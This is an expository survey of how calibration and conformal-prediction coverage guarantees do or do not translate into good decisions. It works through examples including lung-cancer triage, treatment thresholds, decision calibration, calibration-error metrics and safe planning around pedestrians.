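# Whether guarantees on calibrated uncertainty carry over to the decisions based on them

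## What calibration and coverage guarantees promise

Many automatic systems act on predictions that come with a measure of uncertainty. A weather service gives a 30% chance of rain, and a diagnostic model may list two possible tissue types instead of one. Statistical methods can provide guarantees about such predictions, but the planners, software agents and hospitals that use them need good decisions. Research on the connection mostly studies two kinds of guarantee. The first is calibration, which means that forecast probabilities match observed frequencies, so a share p of the cases with forecast p turn out positive. The second is coverage, which applies to prediction sets. A prediction set gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single guess, and its coverage is the probability that it contains the true outcome.

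*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system of this type for patients with non-small-cell lung cancer. A model estimates each patient's probability of suffering a particular clinical event. A standard procedure converts the estimate into a set, which can be {no event}, {event}, both outcomes or neither. A fixed rule then releases the patient without human review if the set is {no event}, flags the patient for urgent attention if it is {event}, and defers to ordinary review otherwise. Suppose the sets have 90% coverage, and an operator wants to know how many of the patients who go on to suffer the event were released without review. Whether the operator can learn this from the coverage figure depends on which patients the 90% is a percentage of.

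### Calibrated probabilities

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines perfect calibration as P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X), where Y is a yes/no outcome and f(X) is a forecast computed from a case's features X. If the lung cancer model gives 500 patients a probability of 20%, about 100 of them should have the event, and the observed rate must likewise match every other probability the model returns.

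A model's estimates of its own accuracy can be right on average and still lead to bad decisions in individual cases. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models decisions from human records, such as loan approvals and judgements of toxic comments. Each model could implement its answer or escalate the case to a person. They first recorded how often each model escalated when the prompt stated the accuracy to expect, and fitted a curve relating the two. They then left the stated accuracy out and used the curve to infer the model's own estimate from how often it escalated. For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the estimates averaged 80% against a true accuracy of 78%, but on individual groups of cases they ranged from 38 points too low (on loans) to 27 points too high (on comments). An agent that decides case by case with such estimates escalates cases it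 could have handled and implements answers it should have escalated. Across all models and groups, 201 of 304 estimates were too high. The inferred estimates are only as good as the fitted curve, but GPT-5-mini's errors are far too large to be explained by a poor fit.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be useless to a decision maker. In the cohort of Li and colleagues, 22.8% of patients suffered the event. A forecaster that ignores every feature and returns 22.8% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, because its only forecast value matches the event frequency. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, compares this base-rate forecaster with the ideal one, which returns the true probability given everything observed, and notes that both satisfy the definition of calibration. But a rule that uses only the base-rate forecast must treat all patients alike,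 either releasing everyone or reviewing everyone.

Höltgen (2026) explains in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration on a set of cases means the forecasts add up to the number of events. A user therefore learns how many events will occur, but not which ones. The count is enough for a bettor with the same stake on every event, but triage requires knowing which patients are at risk, and an expected total of 228 events per 1,000 patients does not identify them.

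Forecasts can also be useful without being calibrated. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, discuss an early warning system in Wisconsin public schools that predicts whether a pupil will graduate on time. Its probabilities do not match graduation rates, even on average within the "high", "medium" and "low" risk categories. Still, pupils in the high-risk category graduate less often than the others. A school can therefore use the forecasts to direct help to the right group, but it will miscalculate if it budgets from the stated probabilities.

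Calibration is also difficult to guarantee from finite data. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which X is uniform between 0 and 1 and the outcome is positive exactly when X lies in the middle half. A constant forecast of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated. But if the forecast rises with X from just under 1/2 to just over 1/2, each value of X has its own forecast, and the outcomes at that forecast are either all positive or all negative. The average gap between forecast and frequency, known as the expected calibration error, jumps from 0 to 1/2. They prove that when forecasts vary continuously, and without assumptions about the distribution, no valid upper bound on this error can reliably fall below the average distance between forecast and outcome.

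The usual remedy is to sort the forecasts into bins and compare averages within each bin. The binned error can then be certified. With 1,000 test cases, their bound puts the true binned error at most about 8 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. But the tilted forecast passes a two-bin test almost perfectly. In practice, then, a calibration certificate covers only the bins and doesn't protect a decision that depends on differences inside a bin.

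### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled data to turn a model's probabilities into prediction sets, without correcting the probabilities themselves. The common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data and fix a score, a number saying how badly an outcome y fits a case x. A simple choice is one minus the model's probability for y.
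2. Take n further labelled cases, the calibration data, and compute the score of the true outcome in each.
3. Sort these n scores. For a target miscoverage α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, report every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.62. The set then keeps every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.38. In the triage system, a patient with an estimated event probability of 0.70 gets the set {event} and a flag. At 0.45, the set contains both outcomes and the system defers. At 0.30, the event has a score of 0.70, which is above the threshold, so the system releases the patient. It does so despite the estimated 30% risk because the threshold is based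 only on how often true outcomes have had scores this high, not on the harm a release could do.

The 90th score gives 90% coverage because of how the new case can rank among the calibration cases. Adding the score of its true outcome to the 99 calibration scores makes 100 scores. If the new case is statistically like the others and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so the 90th smallest calibration score is higher and the set contains the truth. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, and the set misses the truth. The probability of coverage is therefore exactly 90%. For other sample sizes the rounding adds a little, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without ties coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is between 90%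 and 91% for 99 cases. Ties can push coverage higher but never below 90%.

The "+ 1" in step 3 matters most in small samples. With ten calibration cases, leaving it out would select the ninth smallest score, which by the same argument has a coverage of 9/11, or 82%. Including it selects the tenth, with a coverage of 10/11, or 91%. With fewer than nine cases, the required position exceeds the number of scores, so the threshold is infinite by convention and the set contains every outcome.

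The argument holds whatever the quality of the model, so a poor model gets the same coverage with larger sets. Like the base-rate forecast, a procedure that ignores the case can also meet the guarantee. If it returns the set of all outcomes with probability 90% and the empty set with probability 10%, its coverage is exactly 90%. In the triage system both sets lead to deferral, so every patient would go to a human reviewer.

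### Where exchangeability enters

The rank argument's one assumption about the data is that the new case is statistically like the calibration cases. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that the joint distribution of the n + 1 cases stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable cases can depend on one another, as long as the dependence is symmetric.

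The proof uses exchangeability only once, to establish that all 100 ranks are equally likely, and the rest is counting. The ranks are no longer equally likely if something makes the new case's score systematically higher or lower than the calibration scores. Distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution of the calibration cases and that of the cases met in use, can cause this. So can a rule that selects cases for attention based on their predictions.

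The assumption also restricts how developers handle their own data. The scores must be exchangeable as well as the cases. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so scores computed on training cases would be too low, and so would the threshold. The calibration data must therefore be separate from the training data. Even milder reuse voids the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a developer who picks whichever of two trained models has the lower error on the calibration data, then computes the threshold from the same data. To avoid such reuse, Li and colleagues split their patients into three groups: one to adjust the model's probabilities to the local event rate, one to set the threshold, and one to count the harmful releases.

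### One calibration sample, many cases

The rank argument guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over cases, with no guarantee for any subgroup. The average is also taken over the calibration data, so the 90% is the success rate over repeated trials that each draw 99 new calibration cases and one new test case. But a hospital calibrates once and applies the same threshold to thousands of patients, so its own coverage depends on which 99 cases it happened to draw.

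We can calculate how much coverage depends on the calibration sample if the cases are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability alone is not enough) and the scores have no ties. The coverage of a fixed threshold is the share of the population with scores at or below it. Converting each of the 99 calibration scores to this share gives 99 independent random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The 90th smallest follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has mean 0.90 and variance 0.9 × 0.1/101, so its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration samples therefore give the hospital coverage below 90%, and about 6% give it coverage below 85%.

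Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) observed this spread in practice in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of nine types of colon tissue, calibrated it many times on small separate samples, and measured the coverage of each calibration on held-out images. Average coverage was above the 90% target, as the theory requires. With ten calibration images, however, 19% of the calibrations had coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that the Beta formula gives for ten cases (0.85 to the tenth power). With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared.

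They object that advertising a guarantee "for any sample size" invites clinicians to calibrate on far too few cases. This is a fair objection about how people read the guarantee, and the mathematics is not in dispute. With 99 cases, a developer who uses the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th gets coverage of at least 90% in about 94% of calibration samples, but the prediction sets are larger. The developer can instead collect more data, though it takes about 900 calibration cases to reduce the standard deviation of coverage to one percentage point.

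### Coverage, good outcomes and the single case

The conformal prediction guarantee concerns only whether the set contains the truth. It does not ensure that an action based on the set will turn out well or that an individual patient is safe.

Coverage guarantees something about an action when the action is acceptable for every outcome in the set. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) states the general principle that if a requirement on the decision holds for every outcome in the set, it holds for the true outcome at least as often as the set contains that outcome. The max-min rule, which picks the action with the best worst case over the set, relies on the same step. In the triage system, releasing a patient is right for every outcome in {no event}, so at most 10% of all patients are both released and later suffer the event.

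A 90% coverage guarantee is weak when only 22.8% of patients have the event. Among 1,000 patients, it allows 100 sets that miss the truth, and all 100 could belong to the roughly 228 patients with the event. The system could then release 44% of the patients it is meant to catch while its coverage stayed at 90%. In the formula of Li and colleagues, coverage among event patients is at least 1 − α/π, where α is the allowed error rate (here 10%) and π is the event rate, which gives 56%. This can also be a problem in practice, because when events are rare, patients without the event supply most of the calibration scores and so largely determine the threshold. In their audit, adjusting the model to the lower local event rate reduced human review by releasing more patients, including some who had the event. The evidence comes from repeated splits of a single retrospective cohort, so the size of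 the effect elsewhere is uncertain, but the mechanism is not specific to lung cancer.

When a prediction set holds several outcomes that call for different actions, coverage does not identify which action to take. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a prediction set does not indicate how credible each member is, whereas a calibrated probability translates directly into a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff if the forecast is taken as true. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) stresses that the usual step from coverage to decisions also treats "the true outcome" as fixed whatever the agent does. If early treatment of a flagged patient prevents the event, the patient has one outcome if flagged and another if released, and a developer has to say which of them the set should cover.

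Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized" uncertainty, and they compare this mistake to reading a 95% confidence interval as a statement about the one interval at hand. Coverage is an average over patients, so 90% overall can mean 95% for four fifths of them and 70% for the rest. A patient in the smaller group would then have a 30% chance of getting a set that misses the correct label, with no way to tell this from the set itself.

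Better engineering cannot remove this limit entirely. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a method guarantees 90% coverage at every value of a continuous feature, for every possible distribution, then the set for every case must include each possible outcome with at least 90% probability. For numerical outcomes, the sets therefore have infinite expected length. The proof adds to the true distribution a tiny probability of one particular case x with one particular outcome y. A sample of ordinary size will almost never contain the added case, but the guarantee must still hold at x, so the set there must include y with at least 90% probability. The same argument works for any x and y.

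Coverage is still possible within a modest number of groups fixed in advance, each with its own threshold and calibration cases. At a 10% error target, a group needs at least nine calibration cases for its threshold to be finite. Li and colleagues tried separate thresholds for patients with and without the event. Harmful releases fell, but only because the system sent nearly everyone back to human review. It did so because the pilot data contained too few events to support releasing more patients.

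## Acting on calibrated probabilities

If a forecast is calibrated, acting as if it were true (the best response) gives the highest average payoff of any rule that uses only the forecast. A rule that uses other information may do better. The guarantee also requires full calibration, which is infeasible when there are many possible outcomes, so much recent research is about how much calibration a given decision needs.

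### Why the best response wins

Let f(X) be the forecast probability of a positive outcome, and let u(a, v) be the expected payoff of action a when the outcome is positive with probability v.

1. Take all cases with forecast v. Under calibration a share v of them turn out positive, so action a earns u(a, v) on average in these cases.
2. The best response is the action with the highest u(a, v), so no other action earns more on average in these cases.
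3. A rule that uses only the forecast must treat these cases alike or choose among actions at random, and randomising cannot raise the average. Since this holds for every v, no such rule beats the best response overall.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, recall the classical result that forecasts are calibrated if and only if choosing the best action according to them leaves no swap regret in any decision task. Swap regret is the most a decision maker could have gained by replacing each action with a fixed alternative every time they chose it, for example by not treating any of the patients they treated.

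Suppose that treatment has a loss of 1 and prevents all harm from an illness, while untreated illness has a loss of 5. Treatment then has the lower expected loss when the probability of illness is above 0.2. Each patient in a group has a forecast of 0.3, and 30% of them are ill. Treating everyone gives a loss of 1 per patient and treating no one gives an average loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the best response is to treat.

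Suppose that half of these patients have a true risk of 0.1 and half a true risk of 0.5. With a forecast that distinguished the two groups, the hospital could leave the low-risk patients untreated, with an expected loss of 0.5 each, and treat the others, with a loss of 1 each, for an average of 0.75. No rule based on the forecast of 0.3 can achieve this, although the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The base-rate forecaster gives everyone the same forecast, so it has this problem across the whole population.

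The low-risk patients are also worse off than if the hospital had no model and treated no one, since each takes a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) makes the general point that acting on calibrated forecasts is on average no worse than treating everyone or no one, but can harm subgroups.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) separates the payoff lost to miscalibration from the payoff lost because cases with different true risks get the same forecast. It bounds the second loss using the variance of the true risks among cases with the same forecast. In the example this variance is 0.04, which gives bounds of 0 and 0.31 per patient, and the actual loss is 0.25. The lower bound is zero because risks with the same mean and variance could all lie above 0.2, in which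 case treating everyone would be right. The second loss is largest when the forecast is close to the probability at which the best action changes.

### Decision calibration

With more than two outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities, and full calibration requires each list to match the outcome frequencies in the cases that received it. If probabilities are whole percentages, two outcomes allow 101 forecasts, but seven allow about 1.7 billion. Most of these would occur at most once in a realistic dataset, which is too rarely to compare them with observed frequencies. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that the data needed to certify full calibration can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

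A common substitute, confidence calibration, concerns only the probability of the most likely outcome. If a classifier is 80% confident in its top label, that label should be right 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues prove that a user who either reports a label or abstains needs exactly this calibration, provided every wrong label carries the same loss and abstaining carries a fixed loss. Confidence calibration isn't enough for a dermatologist, for whom missing a melanoma is far worse than treating a harmless mole.

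Their alternative, decision calibration, ignores errors that average out among cases receiving the same action. For a single decision problem with known payoffs, it requires for every action a that

E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{a*(f(X)) = a}] = 0.

Here a*(f(X)) is the best response to the forecast f(X), and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when that response is a and 0 otherwise. When there are several possible outcomes, Y is a list with a 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. The formula means that among the cases where the best response is a, the average forecast equals the average outcome. So deciding whether to treat requires checking two groups, however many diseases the model distinguishes.

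The guarantee against swap regret follows from decision calibration. In the group of cases where action a is the best response to the forecast, a has the highest expected payoff under every forecast. Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so a also has the highest expected payoff under the group's average forecast. By decision calibration, that average equals the true frequency of outcomes in the group, so replacing a with another action throughout the group cannot raise the average payoff.

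Zhao and colleagues' original definition covers a whole class of loss functions at once. It requires that

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(f(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(f(X)))]

for every loss ℓ in the class and every rule δ that is a best response for some loss in the class, where Ŷ is an imaginary outcome with the probabilities given by the forecast. The left side is the loss a user would expect if the forecasts were true, and the right side is the actual loss. The no-regret result takes one line:

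actual loss of the best response = its expected loss ≤ expected loss of any alternative rule = the alternative's actual loss.

The two equalities come from decision calibration, and the inequality follows from the definition of a best response. The alternatives are best responses for other losses in the class. The first equality also lets a hospital calculate its average loss before it learns any patient's true diagnosis.

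Zhao and colleagues achieve decision calibration by repeatedly correcting an existing model. Their algorithm searches for the way of grouping forecasts by action that gives the largest average errors, shifts the forecasts in each group to remove the error, and repeats. The number of cases needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the number of outcomes and the precision required. Apart from a small sampling error, the corrections do not increase the squared error of the forecasts.

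### When another use of the forecast could be better

A decision maker without swap regret may still be using the forecast badly. Suppose half of the patients have a forecast of 0.3 and half a forecast of 0.5, but 70% of those at 0.3 are ill and only 10% of those at 0.5. Both forecasts are above 0.2, so the best response is to treat everyone, at an average cost of 1 per patient. The forecasts are decision calibrated because the average forecast and the illness rate are both 0.4. Treating no one would raise the average cost to 2, so the decision maker has no swap regret. But treating only the patients at 0.3 would lower it to 0.75.

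The hospital would have to know the illness rate at each forecast to find this better rule. If it knows only that the forecasts are decision calibrated, the rule is risky, because the illness rates could instead be 0% at 0.3 and 80% at 0.5. Treating only the patients at 0.3 would then give a loss of 2.5, while treating everyone gives a loss of 1 in both situations.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, prove that this holds in general. They compare every rule based on the forecast by its worst average payoff across all outcome frequencies that are consistent with the calibration guarantee. Under decision calibration, no rule has a better worst case than the best response. The proof combines two facts:

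- The best response earns the same average payoff under all consistent frequencies, because decision calibration fixes the average outcome in each action's group and payoffs are linear.
- One consistent possibility is that every forecast is exactly right. In that case no other rule earns more than the best response, so no other rule can have a better worst case.

This covers many more alternatives than the guarantee against swap regret, which only covers exchanging one action for another throughout a group. But it concerns the worst case, so a hospital with data on illness rates at individual forecasts may still find a better rule. Kiyani and colleagues also show that the best response remains optimal in this sense when other calibration guarantees are added to decision calibration.

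The optimal rule changes when the guarantee is weaker. If an analyst has only verified that forecasts match frequencies on average within certain bins, the safest rule is to choose the best action for the bin's average. In the treatment example, if a bin from 0.1 to 0.3 has an average of 0.22, the hospital should treat everyone in it, including a patient with a forecast of 0.12. If the only guarantee is that forecasts are right on average over the whole population, the hospital should ignore the individual forecasts and act on the base rate.

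Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious rule of this kind on two datasets, choosing staffing levels for a bike-sharing service and investment levels for Californian housing. They relied on forecast errors being uncorrelated with the forecasts, a weak property that many regression models acquire automatically in training. On ordinary test data, the cautious rule earned 2–4% less than the best response (0.463 against 0.474 for bikes and 0.207 against 0.216 for housing). Under the outcome frequencies chosen to hurt the best response most, it earned 5–7% more (0.412 against 0.393 for bikes and 0.166 against 0.155 for housing). The researchers constructed those frequencies from the theory, so the experiment cannot show how often they occur in practice.

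### What miscalibration costs

Miscalibration reduces the payoff only if it changes the action. Suppose the illness rate in a group is 0.3 but the forecast is 0.15. The hospital leaves the group untreated and loses 0.5 per patient, the difference between 1.5 and 1. A forecast of 0.9 is much further from the truth, but the hospital treats the group and loses nothing. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the general formula for two actions. When the forecast and the true frequency lie on opposite sides of the break-even point, the loss is the distance from the true frequency to the break-even point times a constant determined by the payoffs (5 in this example).

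If the payoffs are unknown but lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most twice the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and frequency. Suppose the forecast is p and the true frequency is q. Calculating an action's expected payoff with p instead of q changes it by at most |p − q|. This error can make the best response to p look better than it is and the truly best action look worse, each by at most |p − q|, so choosing the best response to p loses at most 2|p − q|.

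An example by Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, shows that the factor of two is necessary. On half of all days the forecast gives a 50.01% chance of rain and it never rains. On the other half the forecast is 49.99% and it always rains. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast exceeds 50% is wrong every day and earns 0, while reversing the rule would earn 1. The expected calibration error is 50.01%. (Hartline and colleagues state the bound without the factor of two, but their own example violates that version.)

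When decision calibration is only approximate, Kiyani and colleagues show that the best response's worst-case payoff is at most mLε below that of any other rule. Here m is the number of actions, L is the fastest rate at which any action's payoff changes with the outcome probabilities, and ε is the largest average error in any action's group, with the average taken over all cases. In the treatment example, with two actions, L = 5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1, a tenth of the cost of treatment.

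Both bounds grow with the stakes. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) studies decisions where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose treating a healthy person does 99 times as much harm as treating a sick person does good. Treatment then does more good than harm on average only if the probability of illness is above 99%. If a model reports 100% for everyone and the true rate is 95%, treating everyone yields 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4 per person, where 1 is the benefit of treating one sick person. Because of an error of five percentage points, following the model is much worse than having no model and treating no one, which yields 0.

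One proposal is to move the treatment threshold to allow for the expected error. If the frequency at any forecast may be off by up to 10 percentage points, a threshold of 8% should fall to 6%, and the hospital should treat everyone if the threshold is 5% or less. Thresholds between 10% and 90% stay the same.

In data on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, the researchers' model was much less well calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, a factor the model did not use. For these patients, using the model with the ordinary threshold was worse at some settings than not using it. A more conservative threshold almost eliminated this harm. But when the researchers assumed a large error for a model trained on plenty of data, the extra caution did more harm than good, so the method depends on a reasonable estimate of the error.

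### Measuring the loss from data

An error measure is useful to a decision maker if it bounds the payoff lost by acting on the forecasts and can be estimated from a finite sample. The most direct measure is calibration decision loss, the largest swap regret of the best response over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that no finite sample is enough to estimate this loss in general, and that the expected calibration error has the same problem.

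Bairaktari and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts vary continuously between 1/3 and 2/3. Each forecast occurs only once in a sample, so someone could replace it in hindsight with the outcome that followed, and the sample appears to show a large avoidable loss. In a task with squared-error payoffs, this apparent loss is at least 1/9 at any sample size, although the true avoidable loss is zero. They conclude that no measure can both bound the swap regret of the exact best response in every task and shrink to zero as the sample from a calibrated forecaster grows.

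The distance to calibration, which measures how far the forecasts are from the nearest calibrated ones, is easy to estimate but does not bound the decision loss. In the umbrella example, the distance is about 0.01 percentage points because a constant forecast of 50% would be calibrated, yet the user is wrong every day. Hartline and colleagues show that adding random noise to the forecasts limits the loss. The noise mixes rainy and dry days, so the user is right about half the time, as with the constant forecast. For a distance of ε, the remaining loss is at most of order √ε, and no method that processes the forecasts one by one achieves a better rate.

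Two proposals from 2025 measure the loss against a limited set of alternatives. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) introduce the cutoff calibration error, which checks forecasts over intervals. It bounds what a user could gain from any adjustment that preserves the order of the forecasts. In the umbrella example, the best such adjustment makes the user act the same way every day and earn 0.5, so the measure does not account for the full gain of 1 from reversing the rule.

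Gopalan and colleagues generalise this to other families of adjustments and determine which of them can be handled with a finite sample. A finite sample is enough for adjustments that cross any given level only a limited number of times, but not for the family of all adjustments that change only gradually with the forecast, even though that family may seem simpler.

Bairaktari and colleagues instead keep all adjustments and change how the user responds. If the user rounds the forecasts and best-responds to the rounded values, each value occurs many times, and a sample can show how often the event happens at that value. An older binned measure already works this way, but halving its estimation error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for the cutoff error. The estimation error of their new measure, SCDL, shrinks at a nearly optimal rate.

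| Measure | Payoff loss it bounds | Can be estimated from a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Best response, all adjustments | Not for continuous forecasts |
| Calibration decision loss | Best response, all adjustments | Not for continuous forecasts |
| Distance to calibration | None, unless the user adds noise | Yes |
| Cutoff calibration error (Rossellini and colleagues) | Best response, order-preserving adjustments | Yes |
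| Restricted decision loss (Gopalan and colleagues) | Best response, a chosen family of adjustments | Only for some families |
| Binned calibration error | Best response to rounded forecasts, all adjustments | Yes, but slowly |
| SCDL (Bairaktari and colleagues) | A response based on rounded forecasts, all adjustments | Yes |

The rounded response seems the better compromise for most users. A hospital, for example, can round its forecasts, but it cannot ensure that a model's errors preserve the order of the risks.

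### What recalibration changes in practice

Zhao and colleagues compared decision calibration with two ordinary methods. Temperature scaling uses one number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible correction. The first test used a neural network with about 90% accuracy on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images in seven categories. The researchers drew 500 random loss functions for choices among three actions and measured the gap between the loss the forecasts implied and the actual loss.

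About five rounds of the algorithm, starting from the temperature-scaled model, reduced both the average and the worst gap more than Dirichlet calibration did. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that users could predict their losses more accurately. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the method still reduced the gap with 1,000 categories, though by less. Dirichlet calibration performed much worse as the number of categories grew. Random loss functions test the method broadly, but they provide little evidence of how much a hospital with a particular loss function would gain.

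Perez-Lebel and colleagues asked when recalibration is worth the effort. They applied six pretrained language models to 14 hate-speech datasets with 11 different break-even points, and compared five recalibration methods. They estimated the payoff lost to miscalibration, taking the break-even point into account. This estimate explained 88% of the variance in the gain from isotonic regression, which fits the best order-preserving correction. Ordinary calibration errors predicted the gain very poorly. Isotonic regression also gave better decisions than the more elaborate recalibration methods and was at least ten times faster.

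Further gains required new information about the cases. Retraining the last layer of the model, or training a second model on the inputs and the first model's forecasts, improved decisions more than recalibration could. Some of these methods took a lot of computing time, one of them about ten million times as much as isotonic regression.

Recalibration can leave decisions almost unchanged. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 model scored answers from other systems. Its scores favored the better option in 66.3% of comparisons without calibration and 66.5% after isotonic regression. An order-preserving correction like isotonic regression cannot reverse a comparison, so it cannot help a user who only wants to know which option is better. A more flexible correction using additional features reduced the rate to 58.8%, because it learned patterns that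 did not carry over to the comparisons.

The stage at which a system recalibrates its scores also matters. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani and Joshi (2026) studied scores that pass through filters and rerankings before an auction uses them. In a live test in two regions, their method reduced calibration error at the point of decision by 60–80% and made the auction more efficient.

### Unknown payoffs and rare disasters

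One objection to decision calibration is that it requires knowing the payoffs in advance, since they determine which forecasts lead to which action. If the cost of treatment falls from 1 to 0.5, the break-even risk falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Patients with forecasts between 0.1 and 0.2 now receive treatment, so a calibration check on the old treated and untreated groups does not cover the new ones.

Several methods reduce this dependence. Kiyani and colleagues show that one forecaster can serve a list of decision problems if it passes the checks for each. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm needs to know only the number of actions and covers all payoffs for that number at once, but it requires more data. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for yes/no outcomes, isotonic regression with enough data is nearly as good as any other order-preserving correction for every payoff function simultaneously. A developer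 who does not know the users' payoffs can therefore still offer them some guarantees, but cannot protect them against every possible misuse of the forecast.

The objection about disasters is harder to answer. These guarantees all concern average payoffs, and a sure loss of 1 has the same average as a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000. A user who considers the disaster worse than its average loss can assign it a larger loss, but small calibration errors then lead to large losses. With two actions and L = 10,000, keeping Kiyani and colleagues' bound below 0.1 requires an average error of at most 5 in a million. Estimating a frequency of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error that small takes about four million cases.

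When forecasting a quantity, the expected value may not be enough to guide a decision. An investor who fears large losses, for example, needs to know more than the expected loss, because the same expected loss can come with very different risks of ruin. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, therefore study forecasts that include additional features of the outcome. They prove that, for these forecasts, the number of cases needed to check decision calibration for the exact best response grows at least with the square root of the number of features, and there may be infinitely many features.

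The amount of data needed no longer depends on the number of features if users choose actions at random, with better actions more likely. But these users sometimes take the worse action on purpose. If two actions have expected losses of 0.2 and 0.4, and the parameter that controls the randomness is 10, the user picks the worse one 12% of the time. Choosing at random is therefore a poor fit for decisions where the worse action could be catastrophic. The guarantee also still concerns an average loss and doesn't limit how often the catastrophe occurs.

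## Acting on prediction sets

Calibrated probabilities lead to good average payoffs, but they do not limit how often a decision turns out badly. Prediction sets can limit this, because an action that is acceptable for every outcome in the set fails only when the true outcome is outside the set. Most of the difficulty lies in the premises of this argument.

### From coverage to a limit on failures

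Let C(X) be the prediction set for a case, Y the true outcome and α the allowed rate of misses.

1. The decision maker picks an action that is acceptable for every outcome in C(X).
2. If Y lies in C(X), the action is acceptable for Y.
3. A failure therefore implies that Y lies outside C(X).
4. By coverage, Y lies outside C(X) with probability at most α, so the action fails with probability at most α.

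The failure rate can be well below α, because an action may also be acceptable for outcomes outside the set. Simeone proves a version for payoffs. With probability at least 1 − α, the actual payoff is no lower than the chosen action's worst payoff over the set. The max-min rule picks the action whose worst payoff over the set is highest.

Step 2 assumes that the agent's action does not affect the outcome. If it does, each action needs its own prediction set, and *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* shows that 90% coverage for each action separately is not enough. The max-min rule favours actions whose sets look good, and a set can look good because it leaves out the bad outcome that is about to happen. With two actions, the rule could choose each one whenever its set misses the outcome, which is 10% of the time, so 20% of decisions would end in an outcome outside the chosen action's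 set. The paper therefore requires coverage of the outcome of the action actually chosen.

Step 4 assumes that coverage holds for the cases in which the agent acts. A system with 90% coverage overall might act on only a fifth of its cases and pass the rest to a person. If all the misses fall in that fifth, half of its actions could fail. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses a related problem by adapting the max-min method so that coverage holds within each group of cases that receive the same action.

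### Planning around a pedestrian

The argument applies to a car that has to cross a pedestrian's path if the pedestrian ignores the car. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for this case before covering pedestrians who react to the car.

Suppose a developer has 99 recorded walks and wants 95% coverage. For each walk, the developer finds the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. The 95th smallest of these 99 distances is the radius, say 0.8 metres. With 95% probability, the next pedestrian stays within 0.8 metres of the predicted position for the whole walk. The prediction set is a tube around the predicted path, and one radius covers all time steps because it is based on the largest error in each walk.

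If the car must stay at least 0.5 metres from the pedestrian, the planner requires a distance of at least 1.3 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position at every time step. As long as the pedestrian stays in the tube, the actual distance is at least 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5 metres. The planner can look for the fastest or smoothest route that meets the 1.3-metre requirement, and the car will come too close in at most 5% of crossings.

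The guarantee fails if the pedestrian reacts to the car, because the recorded walks then no longer represent what the pedestrian will do. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, argue that the walks remain approximately representative if the car drives conservatively.

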